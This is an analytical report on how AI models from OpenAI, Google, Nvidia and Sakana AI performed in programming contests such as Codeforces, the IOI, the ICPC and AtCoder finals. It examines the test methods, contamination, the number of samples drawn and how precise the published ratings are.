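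On Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 (93rd percentile) without any selection strategy. Discarding programs that failed the public examples raised the rating to 2092. The full strategy, which also grouped and scored programs, raised it to 2214. The simple filter therefore accounted for 285 of the 407 points gained.

OpenAI ran o3 on the same six IOI problems after the event. It used a later version of the model than in the Codeforces test, but the olympiad still took place after that version's training data ended. This time OpenAI gave the model each problem whole and submitted the 50 programs that had taken the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, which would have won gold within the official submission limit.

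OpenAI attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. During this training, o3 learned to run checks that engineers had previously built by hand. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the outputs. Checking within a single attempt catches many of the errors that o1-ioi could only filter out afterwards.

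The paper uses this result to argue that a general model can learn its own strategies, and o3 did beat o1-ioi without the hand-built one. But OpenAI also trained o3 with far more computation than o1, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from self-checking. The paper doesn't report what o3 would have scored with the hand-built strategy added. On Codeforces, o3 still relied on a learned scoring function to choose among its programs.

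### Why a contest rating suited reasoning models

OpenAI said it used programming contests because they are hard and a computer can grade them objectively. Automatic grading matters for training as well as testing, because reinforcement learning needs a quick, reliable signal of whether an answer is right.

Contests also left room for models to improve, which older tests no longer did. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI wrote that the best models did so well on MATH and GSM8K, two standard sets of mathematics problems, that these were no longer useful for comparing them. On MMLU, o1 scored 90.8% against 88.0% for GPT-4o, while its Codeforces rating was more than twice GPT-4o's. The human ranking made this gain easy to explain to people who had never written a program, since it showed a rise from the 11th percentile to the 89th.

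The new models' main selling point was that they improve when they think for longer, and contest ratings display this very clearly. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, gives results at three levels of reasoning effort:

| gpt-oss-120b | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating, no tools | 1595 | 2205 | 2463 |
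| Codeforces rating, with tools | 1653 | 2365 | 2622 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.9% | 52.6% | 62.4% |
| MMLU | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |

Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high adds 868 points to its Codeforces rating without tools, but only about four percentage points to its MMLU score. Tools add 159 points to its Codeforces rating at high effort and much less at low effort. The smaller gpt-oss-20b did worse with tools at low effort, with a rating of 1251 compared with 1366 without them.

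Early reasoning models improved less on tests closer to everyday programming than on contests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o1 solved 63.92% of the 65 software projects in HackerRank Astra at the first attempt, about three percentage points more than o1-preview. On Codeforces, o1's rating was 415 points higher than o1-preview's, which gave OpenAI good reason to lead with the contest when promoting o1.

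### Objections and replies

Many Codeforces users doubted the 2727 rating when it appeared. A common suspicion was contamination, meaning that o3 had seen the test problems in training. In a petition for a live test, the user di_z asked whether o3 had solved new problems or old ones. OpenAI's February paper gives a fairly good answer. All twelve contests took place after the training data ended, and OpenAI also searched that data for similar problems. During training, it had tracked progress on a separate set of mostly Division 2 problems, and it built the Division 1 test only once performance on that set was strong.

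Others suspected that o3 needed an impractical number of tries. Some commenters under Qingyu's post had paid for o1 and found it far weaker than its supposed rating, and one argued that the published results were probably real but impossible for an ordinary customer to reproduce. The paper largely confirmed that OpenAI had used many samples. For the test, o3 wrote 1,162 programs for each of 102 problems, more than 118,000 in total. On speed, OpenAI replied that the programs can be written in parallel, so with enough chips the whole process takes little longer than the slowest attempt. It did not give the cost. The later single-attempt rating of 2517 is a better answer to the objection because it is still very high.

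raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, raised a subtler problem. Because Codeforces rewards speed, a model that answers instantly could earn a high rating without solving very hard problems. raoxj took eight recent rounds, looked up the score of the contestant whose performance was closest to 2727, and worked out which problems a model would need if it solved each one correctly within the first minute. In the three rounds restricted to Division 1, it was enough to solve problems of difficulty 1600 to 1700 every time and to have a 69% to 83% chance on the next one, at 2100 to 2400. Allowing for one wrong submission per problem raised these chances but did not change which problems were needed.

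This inference was reasonable given what OpenAI had published by then, but it did not hold for o3. OpenAI had reduced the speed advantage by crediting o3 with typical human scores, and o3 solved very hard problems, including 11 of the 35 with a difficulty of 2700 or more. Its record was uneven, though. In one contest it solved a problem of difficulty 2800 but failed one of difficulty 2000, on which only one program out of 1,162 was correct. A human contestant rated 2700 would almost never miss a problem that easy, so the rating does not reliably show which problems o3 could solve.

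The most popular demand was for o3 to compete in a live contest. Several users said they would believe the rating only if o3 earned it that way, and di_z suggested that an OpenAI engineer could paste in the problems and submit the answers. OpenAI's only live result at that point was from the IOI, where o1-ioi finished in the middle of the field. A simulation run after a contest can use the same rules and grading, but the company chooses which contests to include and can rerun the test if something goes wrong. OpenAI didn't enter o3 in rated Codeforces rounds, but it took part in other live contests in 2025.

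Outside estimates from the period suggest that the ratings from OpenAI's simulations were somewhat high but broadly right. Quan and colleagues gave o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, a rating of 1578, while OpenAI's figure was 1650, according to a thread by the Codeforces user sberens. They rated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT at 668, while OpenAI rated GPT-4o at 808. Percentiles differ more than these ratings suggest. Quan and colleagues place a rating of 1578 in the 89th percentile, while OpenAI places 1673 in that percentile, so the two must be comparing the models with different groups of people.

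### When Codeforces left OpenAI's launch tables

OpenAI stopped including Codeforces ratings in the launch tables of its leading models with GPT-5, on 7 August 2025. The detailed table in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists three coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Aider Polyglot and SWE-Lancer, which is based on paid freelance jobs. It also covers o3 and o4-mini, whose Codeforces ratings OpenAI had advertised less than four months earlier. The main announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), likewise cites SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot as its evidence on "real-world coding".

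OpenAI was still reporting Codeforces results two days before it launched GPT-5 without a Codeforces rating. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says that gpt-oss-120b matches or exceeds o4-mini on "competition coding (Codeforces)". That was generous, since the ratings in OpenAI's own chart were 2622 for gpt-oss-120b and 2719 for o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with gpt-oss*. OpenAI therefore had a working Codeforces test in the week it launched GPT-5.

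Later launches also featured other coding tests instead of programming contests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) presents the model as a tool for professional work, and the coding tests in its headline table are SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified. A specialised coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, followed a week later, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) reports its scores on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* gave selected results to highlight "improved agentic capabilities", with Terminal-Bench 2.1 for coding. At the full launch, according to IT Brief UK, OpenAI added DeepSWE and an index of coding agents from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra's launch table has no programming contest either.

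OpenAI gives no reason for dropping Codeforces in any of these announcements. The closest is a remark in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here*, where OpenAI's Max Schwarzer praises SWE-bench Pro as "more contamination resistant". Concern about contamination can hardly explain dropping Codeforces, because new rounds appear all the time and OpenAI had itself used their dates to rule out contamination.

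Saturation does not convincingly explain why OpenAI left Codeforces out of the GPT-5 table in August 2025 either. An early version of o3 had failed 29 of the 102 problems in OpenAI's test, so a better model could still score higher. However, the rating no longer ranked OpenAI's own models in the expected order, with the small o4-mini 13 points above o3. OpenAI also did not object to contests in general, since the GPT-5 table includes two in mathematics, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

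A change in what OpenAI wanted to sell fits the evidence better. OpenAI told developers that it had trained GPT-5 on "real-world coding tasks" with companies that build programming tools, and it included many of their endorsements on the page. Repairing an existing project is a more relevant test for those customers than solving a puzzle in a few dozen lines of code. OpenAI may also have withheld a disappointing Codeforces rating for GPT-5. The model's large gains over o3 on the other coding tests make that less likely, but nobody outside the company can rule it out without a published score.

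## OpenAI and Google in live contests, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI kept competing in programming contests the summer it dropped Codeforces ratings from its launch tables. Between July and September 2025 it entered three contests against people, and Google entered one of them. A live contest has clear advantages over a benchmark that a company runs itself, because the problems are new and can't be in a model's training data, the organisers grade the answers, and the company has only one chance. But the company still chooses which contests to enter, and the system it enters may differ a lot from the model it sells.

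| Contest | Entrant | Result | What competed | Could customers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2025 | OpenAI | second | an unnamed internal model | no |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | sixth | several general models with a light harness | not the main model |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | GPT-5 and an experimental model | only GPT-5 |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | Google | 10 of 12 problems | an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | only a lighter version |
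| AtCoder heuristic and algorithm finals, July 2026 | OpenAI | first in both | in the algorithm final, a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness | a comparable model, from that week |

### Second place at AtCoder in 2025

AtCoder invites its strongest contestants to Tokyo each year for the World Tour Finals, which have a heuristic division and an algorithm division. OpenAI sponsored the July 2025 finals and entered a model in the heuristic division, in what AtCoder billed as a match between humans and AI. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

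Contestants had ten hours for a single optimisation problem. The rules on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* page required them to wait at least five minutes between submissions, so nobody could make more than about 120. The ranking during the contest was provisional. Afterwards, AtCoder ran each contestant's last valid submission on new inputs, which kept anyone from winning with a program tuned to the earlier ones.

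The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, won after the model had led for most of the day. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives his score as 1,812,272,558,909 and the model's as 1,654,675,725,406, a lead of about 9.5%. The points are specific to that problem, so the percentage can't be converted into a rating or compared with the margin in another contest. A more informative result is that the model beat every human finalist except Dębiak.

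The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* notes that OpenAI's entrant worked for ten hours without human help, but that OpenAI did not say which model it was. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes it as specially adapted, while Understanding AI calls it an internal model trained to be especially strong at reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many programs the model tried or how much it cost to run. The result was therefore good evidence of what OpenAI could do in its own laboratory, but customers could not tell how close the models available to them came to matching it.

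AtCoder had advertised the match in advance, so OpenAI could not have hidden a defeat.

### IOI 2025

OpenAI's specially trained system finished in the 49th percentile at the 2024 olympiad. In 2025, OpenAI entered a new system in the olympiad's online track for AI systems, where it outscored every other AI entrant. It also outscored all but five of the 330 human contestants, which put it in the 98th percentile. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) attributes these rankings to OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu. The new system had the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the students.

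This time OpenAI did not train a model for the event. It ran an ensemble of several models on the same problems, then used another model and a simple rule to pick the answers to submit. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the best model in the ensemble was the one that had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), unchanged. OpenAI had not released that model.

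The result supports OpenAI's earlier argument that general models don't need hand-built contest strategies. However, the cap of 50 applies only to submissions, so a system can write thousands of programs and submit the most promising 50, much as OpenAI had done with o3 on the 2024 problems. OpenAI did not say how many programs its 2025 system wrote.

The missing number matters because it can change the score considerably. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a test in which Nvidia ran its own small model on the 2025 tasks after the olympiad, in up to 50 rounds per subtask. The model scored 439.28 with at most 2,000 generated answers and 507.66 with up to 5,000. The threshold for a gold medal was 438.3, so the first score was less than a point above gold and the second was about 69 points above it.

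### The ICPC World Finals of 2025

OpenAI and Google both entered the ICPC World Finals, held in Baku on 4 September 2025 with 139 university teams. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google's solved 10, while the best university team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Neither system appeared in the official ranking.

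*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) is Google's account. The system was an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google's mode for long reasoning. It competed remotely under ICPC rules, with guidance from the organisers, and started ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Its combined time of 677 minutes would have put it second among the university teams.

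Several Gemini agents each proposed a solution to a problem, ran code and tests in a terminal, and then revised their programs based on all the attempts. Lin and Cheng give more detail than OpenAI gave about AtCoder, but they don't say how many agents took part or how much computation the agents used.

Google's system also solved Problem C, which no university team solved. The task was to find the fastest way to fill a set of reservoirs through a network of ducts, each of which can be open, closed or partly open. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority. For any fixed priorities, dynamic programming, which builds an answer from the answers to smaller problems, finds the best setting of the ducts. By the minimax theorem, the program can solve the problem by searching for the priorities that constrain the resulting flow the most. Plotted against the priorities, the flow forms a bowl,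 so the program can find the lowest point by repeatedly cutting away a third of the range. The solution requires mathematical insight, and Gemini found it within half an hour on a previously unpublished problem.

Google's subscribers could use only a "lightweight version" of Deep Think at the time, and Lin and Cheng report no contest score for it. They say a system similar to the one Google entered reached gold-medal level in internal tests on the 2023 and 2024 finals. Those tests are weaker evidence than the live result because the problems had been public for a year or more and Google did the testing itself.

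OpenAI used two models for the ICPC, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model. Both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit, according to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad (quoted in Willison, 2025). The first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. OpenAI had trained neither model specifically for the contest. OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky later confirmed that both models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access.

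El-Kishky also said that OpenAI would not release the experimental model, according to Crouse's *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders* (2025). Crouse reports that the model solved the last problem on its second attempt, but Rohaninejad said it took nine submissions. Rohaninejad's number is probably more reliable, since he gave it himself when OpenAI announced the result.

GPT-5 had been on sale for four weeks when the finals took place, and it produced correct answers to 11 of the 12 problems. This makes it less likely that OpenAI had left Codeforces out of the GPT-5 launch table to hide a bad rating. However, a stronger model picked from GPT-5's attempts, and OpenAI did not say how many there were, so a customer who asked GPT-5 to solve each problem once would probably have done worse. One commenter under a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings complained that the public version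 had failed to solve the first problem of a recent Division 1 round in more than 40 minutes. This is only one anecdote, but it is consistent with the contest system having more computation or better selection than ordinary users got.

### Were the conditions equal?

OpenAI said its system competed at the ICPC under the same conditions as the students, with the same PDF of the problems, the same five hours and submissions to an official judge. Some commenters under jonathanirvings's post were not satisfied. One quoted a statement that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and suspected that this gave OpenAI more resources than Google. Neither company has published its hardware or costs, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

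Neither system worked out the hidden tests by making thousands of submissions and studying the verdicts, a possibility another commenter raised. OpenAI's system made 20 submissions in total, and Google's made 17 for the 10 problems it solved. The ICPC judge also reports only the type of verdict, such as a wrong answer or a program that ran too long, not which test failed.

More importantly, a university team has only one computer, while a company can run a separate copy of its system on every problem at once. A commenter guessed from OpenAI's closely spaced submission times that it had done so. Models also save the time that people spend typing. Qiwen Xu of China, who won the IOI in 2026, said that he and other contestants spent more than two of their five hours turning solutions into code (Raxmatullayeva, 2026, *From code to reasoning*). So a model can make far more attempts than a person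 in the same time, and beating a human team does not show that it reasons better per attempt.

Lin and Cheng state that the ICPC confirmed Google's solutions as complete and accepted, but did not validate the system, the processes or the underlying model. The judge can establish that a program is correct, but not which model wrote it, how many other programs that model discarded, or how much the work cost.

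Sponsorship is a smaller concern. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *ICPC 2025 World Finals Results* names OpenAI and Huawei as the event's "Diamond Sponsors". Sponsorship might help a company get a place or convenient arrangements, but it doesn't make a wrong program pass the tests, and nobody has produced evidence that it influenced the grading.

### Sakana AI's win and its full record

The best-documented contest win of 2025 came from Sakana AI, a Japanese company much smaller than OpenAI or Google. On 14 December, its system ALE-Agent beat 804 people in the four-hour AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. ALE-Agent used other companies' models, making 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 calls to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The total cost was about $1,300, including around $1,000 for the models, or roughly 20 cents per call.

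The task was to plan production with machines that make apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the task, expected contestants to search broadly for a good overall plan, then refine it with simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. ALE-Agent added a way to rebuild large parts of the plan at once, and it gave value to machines that were not yet working. Nochide had thought the problem would be hard for language models. After reading the logs, he attributed the win mainly to the huge number of attempts and the models' reasoning, but judged that people were still better at one part of the task.

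Both models were on the market, so this result is much closer than OpenAI's or Google's contest results to what a customer could get. A customer would still have needed Sakana AI's harness, which wrote programs in parallel, summarised the lessons from them and used that summary in the next round.

ALE-Agent also competes regularly, with AtCoder's permission, and its account on the site lists all its results. Before its December win, it had often ranked high but never won. Sakana AI puts its overall rating at 2592, equivalent to 66th place among active contestants. Someone who heard only about the win would overestimate the system. OpenAI and Google have no such record, since each entered only a few prominent events, with a different system nearly every time.

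### OpenAI's two wins at AtCoder in 2026

OpenAI again sponsored the World Tour Finals in July 2026, and this time entered both divisions. AtCoder offered an extra prize of 600,000 yen, the "Humanity Prevails Award", to anyone who finished first and beat the AI, but nobody won it.

The heuristic division came first. It again had a single problem but now lasted two days, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* page shows that the site accepted no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. The organisers had picked a problem meant to suit humans, according to Understanding AI, but OpenAI still won by a wide margin. Dębiak, who had beaten its model a year earlier, guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

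In the algorithm division, OpenAI's agent faced 12 human finalists for seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* page lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, or 8,300 in total. The agent solved all five. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the runner-up, who competed as tour1st, scored 4,300. No human solved the third or fifth problem, so tour1st must have solved the first, second and fourth.

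OpenAI's 4,000-point lead in the AtCoder final is easier to interpret than a result on Codeforces, where speed earns points. In the AtCoder final, a problem was worth the same number of points whenever it was solved, and speed and wrong submissions only broke ties. The lead therefore came entirely from two problems that the runner-up did not solve in seven hours.

Two hours into the contest, the agent had failed several times on the last two problems, and it needed about three hours to solve the fourth. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that the agent had usually solved every problem in earlier contests in less than an hour. He said the last two problems were much harder than any AtCoder problems his team had seen, and that OpenAI's system could not have solved most of the contest six months earlier.

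Minaiev described the winner as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that increases test-time compute. It had no internet access. OpenAI was due to release GPT-5.6 that Thursday, so the winner was much closer to a product than the unnamed model of 2025. But Minaiev did not say how much computation the harness used. If GPT-5.6 needs hours of parallel work to solve the hardest problem, a customer who gives it one ordinary attempt may not get a solution.

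OpenAI did not include the win in a launch table, although the timing would have suited an advertisement. The *SLR-Eval* survey lists no AtCoder final among the coding benchmarks of any OpenAI release up to October 2026, though a survey of benchmarks could miss a passing mention of the win. The schedule may also have been an obstacle, because the algorithm division took place on a Thursday too, and OpenAI had probably finished the launch table by then.

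### The olympiad of 2026 and the postponed ICPC finals

The Decoder expected OpenAI to enter the IOI in Tashkent in August 2026, but neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a result. They may have stayed away, or they may have tested their systems on the problems without reporting the scores. A poor score seems unlikely to explain OpenAI's silence, given how well it had done at AtCoder a month earlier. OpenAI had also come sixth at the 2025 IOI, so it may have thought another strong result at a school contest was hardly worth announcing.

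Nvidia did publish a result, and it was higher than any human contestant's. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ginsburg (2026) reports that a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 535.4 out of 600. A gold medal required 361.12 points. The best human score was Xu's 498.27, a figure also reported in People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Nvidia ran the system during the olympiad, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. Ginsburg calls this a prospective evaluation rather than an official entry, but the problems were new, which is the main advantage of an official entry.

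Entrants in a live contest cannot choose their problems, and IOI 2026 also included awkward ones that a company might leave out of its own test. According to the Swiss team's diary in Zhong (2026), *IOI 2026*, only one of the six tasks was of the ordinary kind. Four required the program to interact with the judge, and one required output files instead of a program. OpenAI had left a contest out of its Codeforces test of o3 because of an interactive problem.

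Unlike OpenAI, Nvidia built its system for this one competition. Ginsburg describes the general recipe, which starts with 22,000 selected contest problems and written-out solutions for the model to learn from. The harness, called GenCorrect, then has the model generate several different solutions, test them and improve them in repeated rounds. The results of the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano on the IOI 2025 problems show how much each step contributes:

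| Nemotron 3 Nano on IOI 2025 | Score |
|---|---|
| Before contest training | 130 |
| After contest training | 291 |
| After contest training, with GenCorrect | 468 |

Extra training and the harness raised the model's score from far below the gold threshold of 438.3 to comfortably above it, and the harness added slightly more than the training did. Someone who read only a headline about the final score would therefore learn very little about the ordinary model, which scored less than a third as much on the same problems.

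The Baku finals are still the most recent ICPC World Finals, so a company can't be faulted for publishing a launch table in late 2026 without a later ICPC score. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates of the next finals as 15–20 November 2026, but the ICPC website now lists them as 4–9 April 2027.

### When a contest's name appears in a launch table

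A row labelled "ICPC World Finals 2025" can refer to a live entry or to a test on the same problems after the event, and the two may have the same score. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Nvidia reports that its model solved 10 of the 12 problems from Baku, as many as Google's live entry. But Nvidia ran the test months later, and two of the ten solutions took more than 100 submissions. Google's system used 17 submissions for all ten. ICPC contests add a time penalty for rejected submissions, so a team that worked as Nvidia's model did would be heavily penalized. Nvidia disclosed these numbers in its report, but a launch table would show only 10 out of 12 for both systems.

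Readers can infer less from a company's absence from a live contest than from a missing benchmark score. Any company can run LiveCodeBench or past Codeforces problems at any time, but at AtCoder, OpenAI competed in special exhibition matches and Sakana AI needed permission. A rival missing from the results may have been unable to enter, or may not have asked.

Live contest results are hard to fit into a launch table. The table is supposed to compare a new model with its predecessor and rivals under similar conditions, but each contest takes place only once. To fill the other columns, the company would have to run the older and rival models on the problems afterwards, which would make the comparison an ordinary self-run benchmark. Crouse reports that El-Kishky, who led OpenAI's work on the ICPC, described contests as "a way to benchmark progress" and not a goal in themselves. OpenAI could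 use contests to measure progress and announce the wins separately, while its launch tables mainly covered the work customers were paying for.

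## Google's Codeforces claim for Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, six months after OpenAI launched GPT-5 without a Codeforces rating, Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, its mode for long reasoning. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, describes a "staggering" Codeforces rating of 3455, about 700 points above the highest rating OpenAI had published for any version of o3. Google calculated this rating itself, whereas the ARC Prize Foundation had verified the announcement's 84.6% score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

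### The test conditions

A separate document, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), describes the method in two sentences. Google took all Codeforces contests from April to October 2025 and kept the 222 problems rated above 1500 by clist.by, a site that tracks programming contests and rates their problems. Deep Think had one attempt at each problem and no tools, according to the results table on the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*.

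The dates make contamination less likely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and all 222 problems are later than that. Google refers readers to the same card for the training data of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model underneath the upgraded Deep Think. However, the card gives no separate date for the problems used in reinforcement learning, and by February 2026 solutions to some of the test problems had been public for ten months. Deep Think had no tools, so it could not look up these solutions during the test.

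Google used every contest in the period rather than picking favourable rounds, which can move a rating by hundreds of points. It still chose the months, but that may have worked against it, because Zheng and colleagues found that models did worse on newer rounds. In their tests on contests up to April 2025, o4-mini-high fell from a peak above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to around 1400. They suspect that problem writers had started to exploit the models' weaknesses to make cheating harder. If so, Google's contests were probably harder for a model than the 2023 and 2024 contests OpenAI used for o3.

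The 1500 threshold also removes some chances for Deep Think to lose points. If Google used the standard formula, the estimated rating depends on how many problems the model solved, not which ones, so failing a beginner's problem lowers it as much as failing the hardest problem of the year. A contestant rated 3455 should fail a problem of difficulty 1500 about once in 77,000 tries, so adding easy problems could hardly raise Deep Think's rating, but any careless mistake on one would lower it. Leaving them out saves computation and is a reasonable choice for a strong model.

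The source of the difficulty ratings could matter more. The formula uses only the difference between a problem's difficulty and the model's rating, so if every difficulty were 100 points too high, the model's rating would be 100 points too high as well. Google says it used clist.by to select the problems, but it doesn't say whether the calculation used clist.by's difficulty ratings or Codeforces' own.

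Deep Think had a single attempt and no tools, which is a strict condition because it couldn't run its code to catch mistakes before submitting. OpenAI's o3 had ten submissions per problem, and o4-mini had a terminal. A terminal lets a model test its code and, as Zheng and colleagues explain, work through small cases to find a pattern. When they tested o4-mini-high without one, unusually many of its programs failed to compile. OpenAI's o3-mini couldn't run code either, and among 125 of its failed submissions, 45 more failed on the examples printed in the problem statement than in a matching set from humans.

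"Single attempt" refers only to what Deep Think submitted. Google's system at the ICPC had several agents propose and revise solutions before it submitted one, and Deep Think may likewise consider many candidates before it answers. Google did not publish how much computation, time or money each problem took. One attempt by Deep Think could easily cost more than ten by an ordinary model.

### How precise is 3455?

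Google published neither the number of problems solved nor the formula. It probably worked from the difficulty of the problems, since a contest with its easy problems removed can't be ranked properly against the human entrants. Under the standard formula, the ratings in Google's table imply these chances of solving a problem:

| Problem difficulty | Deep Think (3455) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2512) | Claude Opus 4.6 (2352) |
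|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 99.98% | 95.0% | 88.4% |
| 2400 | 99.8% | 65.6% | 43.1% |
| 2700 | 98.7% | 25.3% | 11.9% |
| 3000 | 93.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| 3300 | 70.9% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 3500 | 43.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Only problems rated above about 3000 can distinguish a model rated 3455 from one rated 3300 or 3600, so the precision of Google's figure depends on how many of the 222 problems were that hard. Zheng and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of Codeforces participants fail to solve such problems, and that none of the models they tested in early 2025 solved any.

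The standard error of such an estimate, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move it, is approximately

SE ≈ 174 / √(sum of P × (1 − P) over all problems)

where P is the model's chance of solving each problem. A problem with P near 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the sum, and one that the model is almost certain to solve contributes nearly nothing.

If the 222 problems were spread evenly between difficulties 1500 and 3500, a rating of 3455 would mean about 206 solved and 16 failed, with a standard error of 53 points, and each further solve would add about 16 points. If the problems stopped at 3000 instead, the same rating would mean about two failures. Two failures would give 3437 and one would give 3561, so a single lucky program would raise the rating by more than 120 points. Real contests tend to have more moderate problems than extremely hard ones, so the true standard error is probably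 above 53. Google does not report a standard error. It averaged four runs on the mathematics olympiad and eight on the physics and chemistry olympiads, but mentions no repeats for Codeforces.

It is also unclear how the rating accounts for solving time. If Google calculated the rating from problem difficulties, speed played no part, although slow solutions lower a human contestant's rating. If it simulated the model's placement in contests, it must have assumed some submission time, and that assumption can shift a rating by hundreds of points.

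Google also doesn't say who judged the model's programs. About 30% of Codeforces problems accept more than one correct output and need a special checking program, which is often unavailable outside the site. Testers using their own checks and small test sets can easily accept wrong programs. Submitting the programs to Codeforces after the contest avoids this problem, and Google may well have done so.

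### Deep Think and the top human contestants

Deep Think's rating of 3455 would have placed it eighth on the Codeforces top-ten list in May 2026. Seven people were rated higher, from Benq at 3792 to Radewoosh at 3461, and tourist was next at 3428. Under the Elo formula, Benq would have an 87% chance of finishing ahead of a contestant rated 3455.

Deep Think's exact place means little because its rating has a standard error of 53, which gives a 95% range of about 3350 to 3560. Within that range, it could rank anywhere from fifth to outside the top ten. In addition, the humans earned their ratings in live rounds, where a top contestant who runs out of time on the last problem loses rating points. Deep Think's figure may not include any such losses.

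AI also affects the human ratings. In *Goodbye 2025* (ink65536, 2026), a contestant describes moving from place 3141 to 3017 in the round of that name after Codeforces removed cheaters. ink65536 concludes that about 4% of the top 3,000 had used AI to write their solutions, and expects that others escaped detection. Cheaters push honest contestants down the standings, which lowers their ratings a little. This probably matters much less at the very top, where few cheaters would finish ahead of a contestant like Benq.

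In a Codeforces post that scored +70, dhuamanilu (2026) called the benchmarks "crazy". dhuamanilu was most impressed that Deep Think had no tools, and asked whether anyone with early access had tried it on recent Division 1 rounds. dhuamanilu assumed that Google had simulated contests, which Google never said. Codeforces users had made a similar request about o3, but this one was easier to meet because subscribers to Google's most expensive plan had the upgraded Deep Think on the day of the announcement. They could paste in a problem from a round that had ended the week before and submit the resulting program.

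Later events make a rating at this level easier to believe. In July 2026, after OpenAI's systems had beaten every human finalist at AtCoder, the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, according to Understanding AI. Those wins came from another company's systems on another site, so they can't confirm the 3455 rating, but they make it quite plausible that a model could match the ten best human contestants.

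### The cells for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2

Google's launch chart compared Deep Think with three other models. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* copied the Codeforces row at the time: 2,512 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 2,352 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a dash for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Google normally takes rivals' scores from their own publications. It found none for Codeforces, because Anthropic reports results on software projects instead and OpenAI had stopped publishing ratings. Google DeepMind ran Opus 4.6 itself, through Anthropic's official interface. Its rule was to use the highest reasoning setting available, and the column label names that setting. The comparison is useful because both models were tested on the same problems, but Google had little reason to look for the prompt or settings that suited Opus best.

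One detail in the document gives some cause for caution. Google left Opus 4.6 out of the mathematics and chemistry olympiad rows because the model had returned empty responses. It doesn't mention whether this also happened on Codeforces, or whether an empty response would have counted as a failure. The even spread of problems between 1500 and 3500 gives an idea of the possible damage:

| Model | Rating | Implied solves out of 222 |
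|---|---|---|
| Deep Think | 3455 | 206 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2512 | 112 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2352 | 95 |

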